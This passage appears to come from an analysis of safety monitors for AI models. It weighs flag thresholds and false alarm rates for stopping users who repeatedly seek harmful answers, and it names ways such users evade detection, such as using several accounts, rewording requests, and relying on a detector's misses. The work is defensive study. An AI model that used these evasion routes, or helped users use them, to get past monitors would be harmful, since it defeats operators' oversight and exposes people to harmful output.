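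Stopping users after one flag on any message would be too harsh. At a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one flag. The operator could wait for a second flag, but this would raise the persistent user's chance of success with the original monitor from 9.6% to 18%. Alternatively, the operator could count only flags on repeated versions of the same request.

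Counting flags works less well if the user spreads the attempts over several accounts. Rewording the request can also change its harm rate, as Angell and colleagues found, so an audit of the original wording may be a poor guide to the next attempt. If the detector misses every harmful answer to a prompt, the user will succeed as soon as the model produces one, unless a false alarm comes first.
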